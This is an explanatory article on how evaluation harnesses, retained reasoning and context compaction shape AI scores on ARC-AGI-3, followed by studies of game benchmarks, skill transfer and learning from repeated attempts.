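A language model has no memory between requests. It works from what the harness sends, up to the size of its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, and the harness can keep or discard that reasoning.

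Suppose one key rotates a blue piece. On its 30th move, a model works this out and concludes that two more turns will open the way. What it still knows on move 31 depends on the harness:

1. The launch prompt asked for an action, and the harness carried only the model's reply over to the next turn, not its private reasoning. If the reply contained only an action, the model would see past grids and moves on its next turn but would have to work out the key's effect again.
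2. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite the model explicitly to write down context for the next turn, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. A model that writes "key 1 turns blue, two more" can read the note on move 31. The current standard harness still works on this principle, so a model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning.
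3. With retained reasoning, the private reasoning stays in the conversation. The model still has its conclusion even if it made no note.

Long games cause a second problem. The harness that OpenAI examined in July dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about the last 40 grids. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33, so a model playing just as efficiently would no longer see the start of that level by the time it finished. With compaction, when the conversation grows too long, the model continues from a summary of it instead of losing the oldest messages.

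When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game afresh on every move. OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The scores of 2026

The table shows the highest score reported for each model. The last column gives results with a company's own features for managing context. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these results come from an OpenAI experiment, and for the later models they come from a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

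| Month | Model | Games | Standard harness | Company's own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
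| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

At launch, Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four models tested. Opus 5's score may understate its ability because ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "High" reasoning setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had completed before, bringing the total to six of 25.

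The standard-harness scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, so it confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 but not the standard scores. Its score for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score in Faisal's report, so its 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

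Comparing scores across the two columns greatly exaggerates progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, reports a score of 99.9%, which news reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the adapter added another 37. The split might be different if GPT-5.6 Sol had an adapter score on the same games, because a weaker model may gain more or less from better memory.

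The harness also determines whether the benchmark can separate the leading models. With their companies' own features, the four most recent models in the table all score near the ceiling, above 97%, and completely failing one of the 55 games lowers a score by 1.8 points. With the standard harness, the same four range from 49.8% to 81.2%, and their order changes. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter.

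### Thinking harder or remembering more

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests the same model on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
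| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More thinking helps a great deal with the standard harness, although a reasoning setting of "none" oddly beats "low". It makes almost no difference with the adapter, where the model scores 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. A probable reason is that, in the standard harness, the model uses most of its extra thinking to recover what it had already worked out. On the runs where both harnesses solved the game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

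The high-effort adapter run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. RHAE does not account for cost, though ARC Prize's leaderboard plots it alongside the score.

The adapter runs also came close to the highest score the formula allows. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on the games they solved.

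### Should every model have the same harness?

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to compare models under identical conditions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's experiment by saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The 2026 paper also argues that a harness built for these games partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should solve the games using only its own visible notes.

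OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models under conditions nobody uses them in. It trains them to retain their private reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retain it too. The 7.8% score had puzzled OpenAI because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed using only the screen. In its view, a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, prompts and software, and the fairest combination to test is the one customers get.

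The paper's objection to specially built harnesses hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. The paper even predicted that good general ideas from harnesses would move into the models' own services. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for making models reason in steps and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning also makes the test more like the human one in one respect, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

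The case for the standard harness is stronger for comparing companies. Each company manages context differently, so adapter scores reflect both the model and its context management. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's service carries forward, so it can't check what the model remembered, as anyone could with visible notes.

Since September, ARC Prize has committed to reporting results from both the standard harness and the adapter on its leaderboard, with a label on each. The standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same simple interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it.

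Even a minimal harness involves choices that affect the result. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't prescribe how to present the grid. A harness can send an image, a table of colour numbers, a list of objects or only what changed since the last move. In the Minecraft experiments described earlier, a similar choice shifted one model's average by 17 points.

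### Harnesses that build a simulator

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything it has observed, and plan its moves inside the program. The model thus builds the forward model that the game doesn't supply and acts as a planning agent. This approach has an advantage under RHAE, which doesn't count moves made inside the program.

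Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that their harness, Schema, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it reached 98.98%. They measured these scores themselves, and their procedure inflates them somewhat. They ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Suppose an agent has an even chance of scoring 60 or 100 each time it plays a game. Its average is 80, but rerunning each 60 and keeping the better score raises the average to 90 without any improvement in play. But luck of this kind can't explain a rise of 82 points.

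The larger uncertainty is whether such harnesses work on games their designers haven't seen. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model search its own history by running Python code. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, since the right strategy was sometimes all they needed, but that gains on familiar games do not reliably carry over to new ones.

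GPT-6 Astra can do some of this engineering itself. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program and added others for combat and predicting patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

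### What the replays show

ARC Prize records every official run along with the model's reasoning, so researchers can study where a model went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff collected the logs of all the public games the two models had played and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy to find failures, and looked for patterns across games.

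OpenAI's staff read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in a similar way. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress, which looked like poor reasoning. When staff examined what the harness sent the model, they found that the model was starting over on every move and losing its early observations. A replay can show that a model forgot a rule, but finding out whether better memory would have prevented the mistake takes a second run with a different harness.

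Astra's replays with the standard harness show how a model can work around the same limit. Astra wrote unusually compact, precise notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for lengthening and shortening two coloured mechanisms. Others list the coordinates of each control, or the turn number with the player's position, direction and what it was carrying. Because a model can keep its conclusions only in visible notes, the standard harness partly tests note-taking. That may explain some of the difference between models with similar adapter scores.

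### A contest without internet access

The annual contest on Kaggle scores complete systems, so entrants may build any harness. Their programs play the fully private games offline, which rules out commercial models. Prize winners must publish their code.

Progress was rapid here too. Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%. Its program was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, so it explored more efficiently than random play. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the same team a mid-contest prize for the best entry up to 30 June. That entry was a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

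The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but the two systems played different games, and only one could run code. Still, the result suggests that an elaborate harness can close much of the gap between a model that fits on limited hardware and a leading commercial one.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry in detail. The entry scored 75.56 on the leaderboard Kaggle shows during a contest, not the final one, so its score isn't directly comparable with the winner's. The system had nine hours on a single graphics card and used an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit.

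Frieder's agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can still read after the conversation outgrows the context window. The files do the same job as Astra's notes and OpenAI's compaction. Part of the performance also came from changing the model, since one of the selected entries switched after six hours to a version trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices in design and training, none of them decisive.

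## Whether skill in a game carries over to other tasks

Frieder designed an agent for one kind of puzzle, and a high score there doesn't guarantee that it would be good at anything else. Researchers have often hoped for more from games. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), by GVGAI co-founder Julian Togelius, argues that a program able to play almost any video game and create many kinds of them would count as intelligent by any reasonable standard. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) expresses the hope that methods able to learn new games quickly will also learn physical tasks, such as handling objects with a robot. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compares working out an unfamiliar game to learning a new job.

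Skill in a game could carry over to other tasks in three senses. Models that do well at games may also do well on other tests, training on a game may improve other abilities, and a method devised for one game may work on problems that aren't games.

### Game scores and other tests

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo et al., 2025) tested 13 language models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048 and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama told mostly in text. Without a harness, 40% of the runs did no better than random play. With a harness that described the screen in text and kept notes on earlier moves, 87% of the runs beat random play.

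One study compared game scores for eight of its models with their results on 20 established benchmarks, using rank correlation. This is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models' ranking on Sokoban was close to their ranking on mathematics and coding tests. The same was true of Tetris and 2048 with pattern puzzles, and of Ace Attorney with a language test. The study left out Mario because Mario scores varied so much between runs.

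With only eight models, two unrelated tests would give a rank correlation beyond ±0.74 about once in 20 times. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, so about five would be that strong by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark. Strong models also tend to do well at everything, so a positive correlation may reflect general ability more than any skill that Sokoban shares with coding.

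Hu and colleagues also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' results in five subjects: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding.

| Game | Correlation of prediction with result | Subjects with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | coding, mathematics |
| Candy Crush | 0.86 | physics, coding |
| Ace Attorney | 0.85 | language, mathematics |
| Tetris | 0.83 | coding, mathematics |
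| Super Mario Bros. | 0.30 | physics, mathematics |
| 2048 | 0.25 | mathematics, physics |

The formula fits eight models with six adjustable numbers, five weights and a constant. An ordinary fit of this kind would reach a correlation of about 0.85 on random data. None of the weights is negative, which suggests that the researchers ruled out negative ones. That restriction leaves less room to fit noise, but the high figures are still weak evidence that a game is made up of these particular skills.

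The low correlations for Mario and 2048 don't show that these games measure something the benchmarks miss. A game's scores can't correlate strongly with anything if the game barely separates the models or its results are mostly noise. With the harness, every model scored between 105 and 129 in 2048, where random play scored 100. GPT-4.1's three Mario runs averaged 2,126 with a standard deviation of 1,778.

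### Training on a game

A training experiment gives more direct evidence because it changes a single model instead of comparing different ones. Hu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and trained one copy on Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris with a four-by-four board and two kinds of piece. They then tested both copies on Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; BIRD, which tests the writing of database queries; and WebShop, where the model has to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop.

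| Task | Before training | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional layout | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
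| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that skill in spatial reasoning and planning transfers to similar tasks but not to mathematics or coding. However, their Blocksworld results suggest that the model may have become better at reading grids rather than at planning. Training on Sokoban more than tripled its score when Blocksworld problems were shown as a two-dimensional layout, but made no difference when they were described in words. Better planning should have improved both scores.

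The WebShop gain may come from practice at acting over several turns and answering in the required format, since the tests used the same prompt format as the training. It can't come from reading grids. Training a third copy of the model on a non-game task with several turns would help to separate the remaining explanations. The trained models also scored 7.5 and 5.2 points lower on BIRD, so game training may hurt performance on some other tasks. The experiment covers only one small model and two tiny games, so it can't show what long training on many games would do for a leading model.

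### From Go to video compression

Methods have transferred between games better than skills have. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, used one algorithm for its three board games, but DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each, so nothing the program learned about Go helped it play chess. AlphaZero also needed the rules in advance. Scientific American points out that self-play requires them to be fixed before training starts.

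MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, doesn't need the rules to plan. It learns to predict the reward for each action, how good the resulting situation would be and which actions are worth considering there. It then runs a tree search using these predictions, so it has in effect learned its own forward model.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers applied MuZero to video compression. A compression program has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame without exceeding a limit on total data. Data used on an early scene is not available for a later one, so the task resembles a long single-player game with delayed consequences. Because the task has no opponent and no natural way to win, the researchers had the agent compete with its own past results, counting an attempt as a win if it did better than the agent usually had on that video. The compressed videos were about 6% smaller than those from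 the standard method at the same quality.

Researchers often test the learning algorithm PPO on Atari games, as in the work on effective horizons. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO has also long been the standard reinforcement learning method for training language models. Its success at Atari did not guarantee that it would work for language models, but games let researchers develop and compare such methods cheaply.

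### What most problems lack

The video example also supports the critics. MuZero did not need to be given the rules, but it still needed somewhere to practise. Video compression suited this because the researchers could run the software as often as they liked, each attempt produced a numerical result, and a bad attempt harmed nobody.

Most important decisions can't be practised the way a game can. Li, Jin and colleagues list the obstacles: real-world practice is expensive and sometimes dangerous, it can expose private data, and nobody can repeat a situation exactly. A doctor can't try three treatments on the same patient and then go back to the one that worked best, as a planning agent does with every move in a game. An artificial substitute takes a lot of work to build by hand and covers only a limited range of situations.

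On this view, even a perfect record in games would show only that AI can handle problems with clear rules, a known goal and quick feedback. Togelius and colleagues at New York University make a similar point about programming in a 2026 paper, which NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises. They regard coding as a kind of game because tests quickly show whether a program works, and they attribute AI's success at it to extensive training on coding specifically.

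### Rules that change during play

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose changing the games. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A player may be uncertain because of chance, such as the roll of a die, or because they haven't yet learned what an action does, which practice can resolve. The third kind is Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, in which the player has no basis for calculating probabilities because they don't know what could happen.

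"Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI Testbeds" defines a game of Knightian uncertainty as one whose rewards, actions, observations and effects can all change abruptly at any point. Its example is a game of chess in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. A trained program's estimates of good and bad positions then become useless, and the program may need extensive retraining.

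Samothrakis and colleagues also suggest a practical test in which agents have no forward model. Agents would train on ordinary chess and then face variants with unusual boards, pieces or starting positions. In the harder stage, they would play a different game, such as poker or backgammon, after seeing only five to ten sample games. The researchers consider existing contests, including GVGAI, too easy because an agent with a perfect forward model has already been given much of the solution. That criticism fits GVGAI's planning track better than its learning track, which provided no model.

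The proposal has its own problems. Language models have been trained on thousands of pages about poker, so testing them this way would require newly invented games. Samothrakis and colleagues also assume that withholding the forward model makes search impossible, but models with the Schema harness have since written their own simulators of ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan. Those games, however, keep the same rules long enough for a player to work them out. A simulator written from past observations would be wrong as soon as the rules changed, and the agent would have to notice the failed predictions and start again. An ordinary benchmark score contains little information about how well an agent can do that.

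### Any new game in tens of hours

Togelius and colleagues propose that a general player should be able to learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on it, in about the time a person needs, which may be tens of hours for a skilled person. They think no current method comes close. When a language model plays an unfamiliar game, they write, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*).

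At the start of 2026, there was good evidence that AI models played unfamiliar games poorly. *AI Gamestore* (Ying et al., 2026) reported in February that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of its games, which were based on games made for people. Results from the following months contradict the stronger claim that models cannot learn unfamiliar games. The leading models now finish nearly all the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games when they can use their companies' own features for managing context, even though they aren't told the rules or the goal.

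That settles one part of the dispute by showing that a model can enter an unfamiliar game, find out by experiment what its actions do, infer the goal and then play about as efficiently as people. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small grids that wait for each move, and a person can finish one in half an hour. A commercial game may take 20 hours or more, show a three-dimensional world and keep moving while the player thinks. RealtimeBench showed that a game's failure to wait can by itself ruin a strong model's results. *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略* (K.K., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in under two hours of game time but needed 23 hours and 38 minutes of real time. Portal dates from 2007, so solutions to its puzzles were probably in the model's training data.

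The strongest result on commercial games came in December. *Lumine 2* (2026) describes an agent of the same name that sees only the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and plays in real time on a single graphics card shared with the game. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. Human players average about 27.3 hours, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

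Lumine 2 had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Human players bring that kind of experience to a new game too, since someone who plays for just under three hours a day reaches 10,000 hours in ten years. A fair version of the New York test would therefore allow training on other games and test what Lumine 2 can do in games outside its training data.

Lumine 2 finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that it had never seen. The expansion shares its controls and combat with the original, so in Samothrakis and colleagues' terms it is closer to a chess variant than to poker. In entirely unseen games, such as Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero, Lumine 2 is reported to have made hours of meaningful progress, but not to have finished them. Its developers trace the recurring failures to memory and to learning during play, and no longer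 consider controlling the character the main obstacle.

AI no longer fails at every new game, but it has not yet met the standard that Togelius and colleagues set. The ARC-AGI-3 results show fast learning in small, turn-based games, and Lumine 2 shows long real-time play in mostly familiar games. None of these results combines fast learning with long real-time play.

### Learning from repeated attempts

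Epoch AI tested learning during play separately, using a little-known board game called Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the rulebook and played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and counted only the last fifth of the attempts towards the score. The models' scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert player's 20 out of 21.

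The models were free to experiment but rarely did. Each attempt begins with a choice of cards that can double the highest possible score, yet they kept returning to a few combinations. They also failed to learn the game's basic defence. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round to "fatigue" and an expert loses 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 points, though Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide helped more.

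These models date from the first half of 2026. In October, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones in *Learn2Play Bench* and did find learning. They wrote 20 text games whose hidden rules contradict common sense or appear in no existing game. In one, agents win promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. The agents receive a goal and a list of actions. They play the five hardest games ten times in a row and the others five times. Each agent's harness determines what it can remember from earlier attempts.

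The table shows scores out of 100. The gain is an agent's average over its last two or three attempts minus its average over its first two or three.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
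| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Without a memory of earlier attempts, Opus 5 did not improve, so the gains in the other rows probably come from experience. These results may differ from Epoch AI's because the models are newer, but the tasks also differ. In *Learn2Play Bench*, a player mainly has to discover a rule, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In Earthborne Rangers, players know the rules from the start, and the difficulty is using them well. Li and colleagues also saw models struggle to use what they knew in their own games. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but then gave rooms away so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere to stay.

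Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still beat every agent. This is a demanding comparison, because between 21 and 30 students tried each game and the researchers afterwards picked the one with the highest score. Opus 5.5 did better than the average of the five best students. People had a clear advantage in recovering from setbacks. After a setback, the three best students set a new personal record on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked.

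How an agent stores its experience also matters. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked better than five methods that stored lessons in other forms or kept nothing, but with Opus 5, two of the summarising methods reached higher best scores. An agent that summarises its experience can record a guess as a rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent failed with a single combination and then wrote itself an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

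The last experiment tests transfer on the smallest scale. Li and colleagues kept a game's rules the same but changed its characters, objects or layout on every attempt, and compared this with repeating the identical game. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game repeated, but by only 2.2 when these details changed. For Opus 5 the figures were 4.1 and 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved no less when they changed. In a game about cooking for a king with secret tastes, some agents had learned a successful dish's position on the menu and chose that position again after the menu changed.
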